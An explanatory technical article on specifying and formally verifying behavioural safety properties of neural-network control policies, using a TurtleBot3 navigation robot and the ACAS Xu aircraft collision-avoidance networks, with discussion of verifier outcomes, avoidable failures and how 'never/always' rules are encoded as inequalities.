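# Behavioural safety properties for neural-network policies: how rules of rational action are specified and checked

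## What is a behavioural safety property of a neural-network policy?

A behavioural safety property is a formal rule about what a neural-network controller may decide in a specified kind of situation. The standard example, from robot navigation, is that a robot must never turn right when an obstacle is close on its right. Engineers need such rules for controllers that learned their task by trial and error, because nobody programmed the individual decisions and nobody can work them out by inspecting the trained network. A computer program can check a precise rule, and a successful check covers every situation to which the rule applies, including those that never came up in training. The name and the example come from *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021).

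The rule has two parts. "If an obstacle is close on the right" is the precondition. It marks out the region of inputs to which the rule applies, here every combination of sensor readings in which the distance on the right is small. "Never turn right" is the postcondition, the condition that the network's outputs must meet everywhere in that region. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, a survey of the field, write the general form as an implication. With *f* for the network, *X* for the region of inputs and *Y* for the acceptable outputs, it reads:

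x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

Anything the precondition doesn't mention can vary. The target may lie in any direction and the left side may be open or blocked, so the rule covers infinitely many situations, and a single bad decision in any of them breaks it. When the right side is clear, the rule doesn't constrain the controller.

### From observation to action

A policy is the function that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. In the systems discussed here, that function is a neural network whose inputs are numbers describing the situation. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. This is most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network outputs one score per available action, and the controller takes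 the action with the best score.

The decision depends only on how the scores rank. "Never turn right" therefore means that, throughout the region, the score for turning right must be worse than at least one other score.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such a policy. The policy acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the sum of rewards over time goes up, with later rewards counting for less. In one common variant, deep Q-learning, each score is an estimate of the total reward to expect after taking that action, so the highest score marks the most promising one. The reward itself can be very plain. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained a small wheeled robot to reach a target with this formula, where *d* is the distance to the target:

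reward at step t = 3 · (d at step t−1 − d at step t) − 0.001

The reward formula added 1 for arriving and subtracted 1 for a collision. It had no term for turning towards a wall. A collision is a deduction like any other, and training discourages it only in the kinds of situation where collisions happened.

Developers usually judge the finished policy by its total reward or its success rate, the share of trial runs that end well. Both are averages over the situations that arose in those runs, so a bad decision that occurs once in a hundred thousand steps hardly changes either. Corsi and colleagues illustrated this with CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their policy broke a safety rule in states that it seldom reached during 10,000 normal episodes.

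Amir and colleagues took 780 navigation policies, all with a success rate of at least 96% during training, and checked each for a situation in which the robot has an obstacle in its path and a free direction to turn, yet drives forward into the obstacle. They found such a situation for 752 of the policies, including all 260 from one of the three training algorithms and 236 of the 260 from the algorithm that did best. Success rate alone had given no reason to prefer any of these policies to another. The count covers policies with at least one bad input and doesn't measure how often a robot would encounter that input. The team reproduced some of the failures on a physical robot, so those failures are not artefacts of the mathematics.

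### Two running examples

The first example is the task in which Corsi and colleagues tested the "never turn right" rule. A TurtleBot3, a small and inexpensive research robot, has to reach a target by mapless navigation, that is, using only its own range sensors and no map of its surroundings. Its network receives twelve numbers:

- eleven laser range readings, spread over the half-circle from 90 degrees on one side to 90 degrees on the other and scaled to lie between 0 and 1;
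- the direction of the target relative to the robot's own heading, scaled in the same way.

Three outputs stand for three turning commands: 90 degrees per second one way, 90 degrees per second the other way, or no turn. The highest score wins. The robot drives at a constant forward speed, so steering is the only thing the policy decides. It cannot stop to think, and next to a wall a wrong turn soon becomes a collision. (Other papers on the same robot change the details. Amir and colleagues, for instance, used seven range readings and added the distance to the target.)

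The other example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It recommends one of five actions, called advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), development had centred on a lookup table that mapped sensor measurements to advisories, but the table took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was awkward for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes.

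Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advisory, take only a few fixed values in the network version, and each combination of those values has a network of its own. That makes 45 networks. Each one receives the remaining five quantities:

- the distance to the intruder, as the other aircraft is called;
- the angle at which the intruder lies, measured from the aircraft's own heading;
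- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own;
- the aircraft's own speed;
- the intruder's speed.

Each network has five outputs, one per advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The robot chooses the action with the highest score, so the two examples are easy to confuse. "Never turn right" requires the score for a right turn to stay below at least one other score on the robot, but above at least one other score in the aircraft.

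The ACAS Xu networks are small, with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still lists them among the regular benchmarks, alongside an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds for every input that satisfies the precondition. Most verifiers negate the postcondition, so that "never turn right" becomes "turns right", and then search for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies the precondition but produces the forbidden output. Amir and colleagues give a toy example of a network with two inputs and one output, and the property that the output is always below 7. The verifier returns the input (0, 2), for which the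 output is 22, so the property does not hold. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that input.

If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. If it runs out of time or memory, or gives up, the question stays open. Katz and colleagues met all three outcomes (a proof, a counterexample and no answer) when they checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Papers use the label "SAT" in opposite ways. In Katz's work it means that the search found a counterexample, while Corsi and colleagues use it for a property that holds.

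Testing, by contrast, supports conclusions only about the situations in which the tester runs the controller. Earlier certification work on the aircraft system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a faulty region can lie between any two tested points. A better search method finds more violations but can still miss some. On their robot policies, Amir and colleagues compared a verifier with a gradient-based attack, a fast method that follows the slope of the network's outputs towards a violation. Over 2,340 collision checks, the verifier found 2,126 violations and the attack found 1,421. When the attack finds no violation, the developer learns little, because the attack can never establish that none exists.

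*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes simulation-based testing as more flexible and easier to scale to complicated physical systems, but with conclusions that depend on how well the sampled conditions represent real ones. A simulation also runs the policy together with the machine it controls, whereas a check of "never turn right" concerns a single run of the network.

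A verifier's proof can be wrong. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed and monitored the rounding errors, but acknowledged that this approach does not guarantee a correct verdict. The organisers of the verification competition deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one.

Searching for a counterexample is hard because the network's ReLU units can be active or inactive in so many combinations. A unit passes its input on unchanged when active and outputs zero when inactive. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function and the search becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of a single ACAS Xu network.

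Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete. In practical terms, a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method quickly decides, for every network, whether one exists. Their argument translates a classic hard problem of logic into a network. That problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of clauses, each of the form "this or this or this". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

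y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 exactly when at least one of the three terms is true, and a single ReLU unit is enough to compute it. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such logic problem too. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof and repaired them. They also showed that the difficulty remains for networks with just one hidden layer and one output, so shrinking the architecture is no general way out.

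This is the worst case, and checks are often faster in practice. Katz and colleagues found that fixing the states of about a tenth of the units often determined the states of all the others. Their original runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By the time of *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the organisers allowed 116 seconds per check. Amir and colleagues' single-step collision checks on the robot usually ended within seconds.

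### How this differs from local robustness

Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns a different kind of property, local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the network's decision the same. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at a point *x* if it makes the same decision at every point *x′* whose coordinates each differ from those of *x* by at most δ. They tested five points on one ACAS Xu network. At the first, the verifier found a changed advisory within δ = 0.05 and proved there was none within δ = 0.025.

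Robustness of this kind matters when sensors are noisy or someone tampers with the input, but it does not measure whether a decision is good. A robot policy that still turns right into a wall when its sensor readings change slightly is robust at that input, but it violates the behavioural rule. A policy that wavers between turning left and going straight when an obstacle is close on the right fails the robustness test but follows the rule, because neither action is a right turn. Robustness also covers only a small neighbourhood of one chosen input, while the condition "an obstacle is close on the right" covers a large part of the robot's possible observations.

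Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that when the precondition is a small neighbourhood of one state, proving that no input in it leads to an unsafe action may amount to proving robustness there. They also use "behavioral property" more broadly than the 2021 paper did, for any pairing of an input region with a condition on the outputs. In their account, the region is typically such a neighbourhood.

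### The 2021 proposal

Existing verification tools were fast when the input region was narrow and the correct behaviour was well known in advance. Corsi and colleagues objected that writing enough of these narrow properties requires a deep understanding of the task, which nobody may have for a robot in an unfamiliar building. They also feared that holding a policy to many strict requirements during training could make it worse at its task. They therefore proposed a few broad rules of conduct, meant to ensure that the policy "makes rational decisions". They wrote three for the robot: it must not turn left when an obstacle is close on the left, must not turn right when one is close on the right, and must go straight when the target is ahead and no obstacle is in view. For aircraft they used only two, which forbid turning towards a close intruder. A trained policy rarely obeys such a broad rule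 over the rule's whole input region, so a verdict of "violated" is nearly always true and seldom useful. They instead measured the violation rate, which is the share of the region on which the policy fails.

Later work on the same robot task followed this pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (2021) has five rules, some of them positive commands, such as turning right when there are obstacles both in front and on the left. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) has three main rules. But the approach only partly fulfils its promise of doing without deep knowledge of the task. In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), two of whom co-wrote the original work, note that the usual three to five hand-written rules still depend on knowing the robot's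 dimensions and speed and the kind of obstacles it will meet, and that they leave some unsafe situations uncovered. For a machine with more complicated dynamics, such as a four-legged robot with many joints, they doubt that anyone could write the rules by hand.

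## When is breaking a property an irrational decision?

Corsi and colleagues explain "rational" through examples, such as the rule "never turn right", but never define it. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* likewise describes its rules as shaping "rational, safe behaviors" without further explanation. In this literature, a rational decision is one that avoids an action that is plainly bad in the situation described. Decision theorists set a much stricter standard, under which a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

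The informal notion leaves open how strictly a policy has to follow a rule. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi's doctoral thesis (2023), distinguishes soft requirements from hard ones. In a motor race, keeping to the ideal line is a soft requirement, because a driver should leave it to overtake or to cope with heavy rain. Not driving straight into an obstacle is a hard requirement, because doing so is intolerable in any context. The thesis reserves formal verification for hard requirements of this kind, yet its chapter on behavioural properties repeats the 2021 wording, which calls rules like "never turn right" soft constraints. The label affects how a violation should be judged, because breaking a soft rule can be the right decision.

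### How a policy can break a rule and still maximise its reward

Reinforcement learning aims at the decision theorist's kind of rationality, with reward in the place of utility. The training algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *aₜ* in state *sₜ*, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The formula contains no rule of conduct, so a policy can score well on it while breaking one.

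Sometimes the forbidden action earns more reward. Some of the simulated rooms in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* contain obstacles that the laser detects but the robot can drive through. The simulator records each crossing as a cost, separate from the reward, and the run continues. A robot can therefore earn more by going through an obstacle than by going round it. In the test room, policies trained on reward alone reached an average of 10.0 targets, compared with 7.7 for policies that also lost reward for rule violations.

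Even when a collision lowers the reward, a small risk of one can be worth taking. Under the reward formula of Amir and colleagues, progress towards the target adds up to the same total on every route, so a short cut gains only 0.001 for each step it saves, or 0.05 for fifty steps. A collision lowers the reward by at least 2, through a deduction of 1 and the loss of a bonus of 1. Without discounting, a short cut along a wall that saves fifty steps can therefore raise the expected reward even if it adds a 2 per cent risk of collision.

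The policy also never reaches some states. Its decisions there have no effect on J, so it can be optimal and still steer into a wall in every one of them.

Corsi and colleagues trained six aircraft policies that all achieved the maximum cumulative reward, but the policies' violation rates on the two rules about close intruders ranged from about 5 to about 50 per cent. In their robot experiments, compliance with the rules fell late in training, which they attributed to the policies learning shorter and more dangerous paths. This explanation fits the short-cut arithmetic, but they did not test it separately. Compliance was also surprisingly high at the start, when the untrained policies mostly stayed still or moved around the same spot, so a policy can obey every prohibition without doing anything useful.

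### Four conditions for calling a violation a mistake

A violation shows that the policy decided badly only if four things are true:

- the policy's inputs reveal the danger;
- the forbidden action leads to harm throughout the region that the precondition describes;
- a better action is available;
- the policy can obey all the properties that apply at the same time.

Corsi and colleagues do not set out these conditions, and their own rules meet some of them and miss others.

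The condition on inputs can fail even though a precondition refers only to numbers that the network receives, because different situations can produce the same numbers. Some obstacles in the 2023 simulations move at a constant speed, but the network receives only the current distances and the position of the target. An obstacle approaching from the right and one moving away to the right can therefore produce identical readings, and a policy has to treat them alike. The inputs can also miss a danger entirely. If eleven laser rays are evenly spread over a half-circle, neighbouring rays are 18 degrees apart, and an object 30 centimetres wide can stand between them at a distance of one metre. A policy that steers into such an object breaks no property, and its decision is not irrational.

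Harm throughout the region is a demanding condition, because one harmless case is enough to defeat it. Take the aircraft rule "if an intruder is close on the left, never turn left". It takes no account of where the intruder is heading. An intruder that is crossing quickly from left to right will soon be on the right, and a left turn may then take the aircraft safely behind it. Speed matters in the same way. A distance that is dangerous for a robot at full speed can be harmless at a crawl, so a rule written for the worst case also forbids some turns that would do no damage. (The choice of these distances is a subject of its own.)

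### The drone and the dead end

Whether a better action exists depends on what the precondition requires of the other directions. Corsi and colleagues illustrated their notation with a simplified drone that measures its distance to obstacles in four directions and can turn left or right. The rule in words is that if an obstacle is close on the right and the other directions are free, the drone always turns left. In symbols:

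x₀ ∈ [0, 0.07] and x₁, x₂, x₃ ∈ (0.07, 1] ⇒ y₀ < y₁

The distances on the right and left are x₀ and x₁, and the other two distances are x₂ and x₃, all on a scale where 1 means a metre or more. The scores for turning right and left are y₀ and y₁, and the drone takes the action with the higher score. Because the precondition requires space on the left, a drone that turns right has failed to take an available way out.

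The formula is weaker than the verbal description. "Free" means more than 7 centimetres away, so a wall 8 centimetres to the left counts as free space. Seven centimetres is the smallest distance from which the drone can still escape at top speed by turning the other way. If an obstacle is closer than that, a left turn may come too late. Turning left is still the less bad choice, but a collision would not show that the policy had chosen wrongly.

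For the TurtleBot3, the same paper dropped the requirement about the other directions, so the bans on turning left and turning right apply whatever lies elsewhere. If the robot is in a dead end, with walls close on the left, on the right and ahead, the bans rule out both turns. The rule about going straight towards a visible target doesn't apply, because there are obstacles in view. Since the robot cannot slow down or stop, the only action that obeys every rule is to drive straight into the wall.

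Breaking a rule may be the best choice here. A robot that moves forward at speed *v* while turning at 90 degrees per second follows a circle with a radius of about 0.64 · *v*. At a plausible speed of 0.2 metres per second, the radius is 13 centimetres, and a half-turn needs about 25 centimetres of width plus room for the robot's body. If the wall on the right is only just near enough to count as close, the robot might have room to turn right, while going straight would certainly cause a crash. A verifier would still report the right turn as a violation, and it would count going straight as compliant despite the crash.

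Dead ends probably distort a policy's score very little. Suppose that each rule tests a single laser ray and that "close" means the nearest 5 per cent of the ray's range, as in the front-obstacle rule of the 2023 paper. Of all the inputs with an obstacle close on the right, only 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent, also have obstacles close ahead and on the left. Dead ends therefore cannot explain why a policy breaks the rule on half of the region. They matter more in use, because real buildings have many corners and narrow passages, so a robot meets dead ends far more often than they occur in randomly drawn readings.

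### Rules that no policy can obey together

In the 2021 dead end, the rules permit one action. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* also prohibits going forward when an obstacle is close in front. If this rule is added for the 2021 robot in the same dead end, the three prohibitions exclude all three commands. Every network then breaks at least one of them, so we can't learn anything about the policy from the violation. The 2023 robot also controls its speed, so it can obey all three prohibitions if it can stop.

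For every input *x*, at least one action must be acceptable under all the properties whose preconditions contain *x*. When each rule prohibits a single action, a conflict takes as many rules as there are actions. Rules that command an action conflict much more easily, because two that command different actions conflict wherever their preconditions overlap. For example, a command to turn right when there are obstacles in front and on the left must also require space on the right, or it will contradict the ban on turning right. A designer can find such conflicts before training, because the preconditions are ranges of numbers and it is simple to check whether ranges overlap.

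Properties overlap in practice. As training progressed in the 2023 study, the unsafe states the robot reached fell under more properties at once. According to the paper, this suggests rare situations in which the robot must avoid more than one action. After each unsafe event, the training method also adds a rule that forbids the robot from repeating the action in a small area around that state. The paper states that such a rule does not handle states in which several actions are unsafe.

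### ACAS Xu property 2

The aircraft networks provide a documented case in which engineers examined a violation and decided that the behaviour was acceptable. Property 2 of the ten that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is very far away and much slower than the aircraft. The precondition sets three limits:

- the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away, about 17 kilometres;
- the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more;
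- the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less.

In these conditions, "clear of conflict", which tells the aircraft to carry on, must never have the highest of the five scores. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score, so the property requires that the system never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst advice.

The team tested the property on the 36 networks that handle cases where the previous advisory was a turn. It held for one network and failed for the other 35, which ranked "carry on" last when the only other aircraft was 17 kilometres away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, although it looks like a serious defect. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that has been told to turn may be told to keep turning even after the intruder is far away.

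On this verdict, the fault was in the rule, which assumed that any advice to turn is bad when the intruder is distant. The verdict is reasonable because the condition about harm isn't met. Aircraft speeds in these tests go up to 1,200 feet per second, so even two aircraft flying straight at each other need at least 44 seconds to meet, and an unnecessary turn at that range is only a nuisance. However, a bias towards repetition explains why some other advisory ranks first, but doesn't fully explain why "clear of conflict" ranks last, below strong turns in both directions. Katz and colleagues say no more about it.

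Property 8 covers a large vertical separation after a "weak left" advisory. It allows the network either to declare the aircraft clear of conflict or to continue with "weak left", so it permits the behaviour that broke property 2. The network still violated it. This time the team treated the result as a real error, because the network's advice differed from that of the lookup table it had been trained to imitate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

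The table gave the engineers a standard independent of both the rule and the network. Without such a standard, engineers can easily excuse any awkward violation after the fact. A robot that learned by trial and error has no such table, so its engineers need another way to decide whether the policy or the rule was wrong.

### Blaming a policy only for avoidable failures

Researchers who test policies in AI planning, the field concerned with computing sequences of actions that reach a goal, compare what a policy achieves with what it could have achieved. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, argue that a state exposes a bug only if some other policy would do better from it. Formally, a state *s* is a bug if V^π(s), the result that policy π achieves from *s*, differs from V\*(s), the best result that any policy can achieve from *s*. When the aim is to avoid accidents,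 a run scores 1 if it stays free of failure and 0 if it doesn't, so a bug is a state from which π fails and another policy would not. They call this an avoidable failure. If the robot in the dead end really has no way out, its failure is unavoidable and the state is not a bug.

Counting every failure as a mistake can make a policy look much worse than it is. Steinmetz and colleagues generated test states by random walks steered towards states where the policy did badly. In three of their planning problems, the agent can get into states from which no plan reaches the goal. Of the test states from which the policy failed in these problems, at most 4.6 per cent on average were bugs, and in one problem none were. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) found that at least half of the failures they checked in a simulated moon landing were unavoidable.

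Steinmetz and colleagues also give a reason for judging whole runs instead of single decisions. Suppose there are two states, each with one action that leads to the goal and another that leads to the other state. If cost doesn't matter, moving to the other state is never a mistake in itself, because the agent can still reach the goal from there. But a policy that always moves to the other state never reaches the goal, even though each of its decisions belongs to some optimal policy. A rule about single decisions could miss this failure. The drawback of judging whole runs is that a state can count as a bug even when the action taken in it is optimal, because the error comes later.

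Confirming a bug is hard because the tester has to show that a better policy exists. In general, this is as difficult as solving the planning problem, and people train networks for problems where planning is too slow. Testers therefore use oracles, procedures that recognise some bugs and miss others. Eniser and colleagues based theirs on metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's answers relate to each other when nobody knows the right answer. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates the technique with factorials. Whatever value a program gives for *n*!, its value for (*n* + 1)! must be *n* + 1 times as large.

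For policies, the relation is that a policy should not do worse when the task gets easier. Take a driving scene *s*, and a scene *t* that is the same except that one car is missing. Let P be the probability that the tested policy crashes and P\* the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve. Removing a car cannot make the best result worse, so if the tested policy crashes more often in the easier scene, then:

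P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s) ≤ P(s) < P(t)

Some policy must therefore do better in *t* than the tested one, which proves a bug without the tester having to find that policy. In practice, the tester estimates the crash probabilities from repeated runs, 50 per state in this study, so the proof is only as reliable as the estimates. On a simulated two-lane highway, where exact answers could be computed, the method found 553 bugs on average, compared with 589 for a perfect oracle.

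Eniser and colleagues also tried a rule about single decisions: if an action works in the harder scene, the policy should choose the same action in the easier one. For this comparison they fixed the random events in each run. The rule correctly identified 40 bugs, while comparing outcomes identified 71 and a perfect oracle 80. The team devised this crude rule for the comparison and built no knowledge of driving into it, so the result is not decisive evidence against behavioural properties. But it shows why the choice of action alone is weak evidence, since two different actions can both be safe. Passing these tests also proves little, because metamorphic relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient, according to *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing policies.

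### What each account needs to know

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, bring the idea of avoidable failure back to single decisions. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid failure from it whatever chance events occur. A fault is a decision taken in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the states before that decision all count as bugs, including the moment when the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier. The fault is the particular decision that gave up the guarantee of safety. (Control envelopes, which come up later, rest on the same boundary between safe and unsafe states.)

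| Finding | What the engineer has to supply | What the finding establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Violated behavioural property | The network, and a judgement that the forbidden action is bad throughout the region | The policy takes the forbidden action for some input |
| Bug found by search | A simulator or model, a definition of failure, and a better policy from that state | The policy fails where another would not |
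| Bug found by comparison | A simulator, a definition of failure, and a way to make the task easier | The same, without having to find the better policy |
| Fault | A model of every possible outcome, and proofs of which states are safe | This decision gave up a guarantee of safety |

Checking a behavioural property requires the least machinery but relies most on its author having written the right rule. It needs no simulator, and a proof covers the whole region, but only for the rule as written. If the rule is wrong, as with property 2, the verifier will report violations that aren't mistakes. Testing gives better grounds for concluding that the policy is at fault, but it needs a model or simulator that represents the world well. The extra computation need not be prohibitive. Jain and colleagues found that deciding whether a state is safe was often fast on their benchmarks, although proving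 that no safe policy exists was harder.

The two approaches differ on when the robot goes wrong in the dead end. By Jain and colleagues' definition, none of the robot's actions is a fault once walls surround it and it cannot escape. The fault was driving in while it still had room to turn, when the walls may not have been close enough for any of the 2021 rules to apply. But Jain and colleagues assume that the policy can observe the complete state, and a robot with a short-range laser may have entered the passage before it could detect the end. In that case, entering was still a fault by their definition, but it was not irrational, because the robot's inputs did not distinguish the dead end from an open corridor.

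## How is a property written so that a verifier can check it?

Verifiers accept only inequalities between numbers, so an engineer has to turn words such as "close", "right" and "never" into limits on the network's inputs and conditions on its outputs. If the sensor readings run from 0 to 1, "an obstacle is close on the right" can become an interval such as 0 to 0.05 for the reading on the right. The upper limit depends on the robot's size and speed. Every other input keeps its full range. The outputs are harder to specify because there are two ways to constrain them, and only one expresses a choice between actions.

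### Intervals and comparisons

The older form confines one output to an interval. With ∧ for "and", Corsi and colleagues write it as:

x₀ ∈ [a₀, b₀] ∧ … ∧ xₙ ∈ [aₙ, bₙ] ⇒ yⱼ ∈ [c, d]

A fixed limit on one output suits an output that means something by itself, such as a motor speed. Property 1 of ACAS Xu also has this form. When the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. But this limit doesn't determine which advisory the system gives, because the system chooses the one with the lowest score. If "clear of conflict" has a score of 1,400, the system chooses it when the other four scores are 1,450, but not when one of them is 1,300.

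The 2021 proposal therefore compares two outputs:

x₀ ∈ [a₀, b₀] ∧ … ∧ xₙ ∈ [aₙ, bₙ] ⇒ yⱼ > yᵢ

A verifier usually can't tell which of two scores is higher throughout a region from their ranges alone, because the ranges don't record which values occur together. If the top of one range lies below the bottom of the other, the ranking is settled. Usually the ranges overlap, though, and then they don't determine the ranking, even if the verifier has computed them exactly. For example, take two scores, y₀ = x + 0.1 and y₁ = x, with x between 0 and 1. Their ranges are 0.1 to 1.1 and 0 to 1, which overlap almost completely, yet y₀ is higher for every x.

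ProVe, the verifier that Corsi and colleagues built, avoids this problem by splitting the region into small pieces and comparing the ranges on each piece. In the example, pieces narrower than 0.1 are small enough, so eleven equal pieces give the answer. The alternative is to subtract one output from the other first. The difference y₀ − y₁ is 0.1 everywhere, and "the difference is above 0" is a property in the older interval form. Corsi and colleagues accepted that engineers can adapt this form to simple decisions, but objected that doing so requires modifying the network by hand and makes the check take longer.

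### "Always", "never" and "only"

One comparison is enough for the drone, which has two actions. The TurtleBot3 has three and the aircraft five, so their rules need several comparisons. Suppose that the highest score wins, and let A be the set of actions that a rule permits. The policy chooses from A exactly when the best score inside A is higher than the best score outside it:

max { yᵢ : i in A } > max { yₖ : k not in A }

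For "always j", the set A of allowed actions contains only j, so j has to score higher than every other action. For "never k", A contains everything except k, so k only has to score lower than some other action. For "only j or m", the higher-scoring of the two has to score higher than all the rest. If the policy picks the action with the lowest score, as in ACAS Xu, the inequalities reverse and the minimum replaces the maximum.

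| Rule | Highest score wins | Lowest score wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always j | yⱼ > yᵢ for every other action i | yⱼ < yᵢ for every other action i |
| Never k | yᵢ > yₖ for at least one other action i | yᵢ < yₖ for at least one other action i |
| Only j or m | max(yⱼ, yₘ) > yᵢ for every remaining action i | min(yⱼ, yₘ) < yᵢ for every remaining action i |

In a "never" rule, the action that scores higher than the forbidden action k may change from one input to the next. With a wall on the right, a sensible robot turns left where the left is open and goes straight where it isn't. This robot would violate a property that required "left" to score higher than "right" across the whole region, even though it never turns right. Corsi and colleagues state the condition correctly for a Panda robot arm, whose network has two outputs per joint, one for each direction of rotation. When a joint has reached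 its limit, the score for turning it further must be lower than at least one of the other scores.

Any such rule can be reduced to a single number, as Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, showed. Each comparison becomes a difference between two scores, "every" becomes the smallest of the differences, and "at least one" becomes the largest. For "never k" the result is:

margin = max { yᵢ − yₖ : i ≠ k }

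A negative margin means that the network breaks the rule at that input, and its size shows by how much. One tool for repairing faulty networks searches for counterexamples by minimising the margin with an ordinary optimiser. This search is fast but can miss some counterexamples, so the tool runs a verifier at the end.

### Ties

A margin of zero means that the forbidden action ties for the best score. The outcome then depends on the code that reads the scores, which often takes the first of the tied actions. A rule that requires the margin to be > 0 counts a tie as a violation, while ≥ 0 allows it. Published rules differ on this. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use ≤ to encode ACAS Xu property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, so a tie satisfies it. The algorithm in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* counts a tie as a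 violation. The strict version is safer because a proof then holds however the code breaks ties, but a verifier may return an input on which the controller wouldn't take the forbidden action.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties matter because a verifier and the deployed software can round numbers differently. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a small fixed tolerance. In principle, one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers now require a counterexample's input to satisfy the precondition exactly. If the outputs miss their condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points,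 but its answer doesn't count against a tool that proved the property.

### A common slip with "never"

It is easy to write "never k" too strongly. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* gives the condition as:

yₖ < yᵢ for every i ≠ k

The formula requires action k to have the lowest score, but the rule only requires that k not have the highest. For example, a robot that must not go forward might score forward 2, left 1 and right 3. It turns right and obeys the rule, but the formula fails because forward scores higher than left. If every ranking of three actions were equally likely, a policy would take the forbidden action a third of the time, but the formula would fail two-thirds of the time. With *n* actions, these shares are 1/n and (n − 1)/n, so the gap between them grows with the number of actions.

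The algorithm in the same paper checks the weaker, correct condition. It adds an output layer that subtracts the forbidden action's score from every score:

y′ᵢ = yᵢ − yₖ

The algorithm then counts a violation if the largest result is zero or less. In the paper's example, the forbidden action scores 3 and the others score 1 and 2. The new layer gives 0, −2 and −1, so the largest result is 0 and there is a violation. For the robot that turned right, the layer gives 0, −1 and 1, so there is no violation. The forbidden action's own difference is always 0, so the largest result is 0 exactly when no other action scores higher. The error in the formula therefore doesn't affect this algorithm's violation counts, but an engineer who copies the formula into a verifier will get too many violations. A later survey by Marzari and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, gives the correct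 condition for "never forward" as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, where y₀ is the score for going forward.

The extra layer is only a convenience for the 2023 algorithm, which runs the network on sampled inputs. For a verifier that computes ranges, the order of operations affects the result. In the earlier example, subtracting the range 0 to 1 from the range 0.1 to 1.1 gives −0.9 to 1.1, so the verifier still can't tell which output is larger. But the subtraction and the network's last layer are both linear, so an engineer can multiply them into one layer before the verifier computes the range. The verifier then finds that the difference is always 0.1.

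### Continuous actions

Some networks output a command, such as a turning speed, instead of a score for each action. There are no scores to rank, so the interval form is again the natural choice. If positive numbers mean left, "never turn right" becomes "the turning speed is at least 0". The engineer also has to decide whether a slight drift counts as a turn. Setting the lower limit to −2 degrees per second instead would allow a drift to the right of up to that speed.

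The permitted interval can itself depend on the situation. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, LinearizeNN, concerns a network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The query asks whether the output *f(x)* stays within a margin of a simple linear formula:

A·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U

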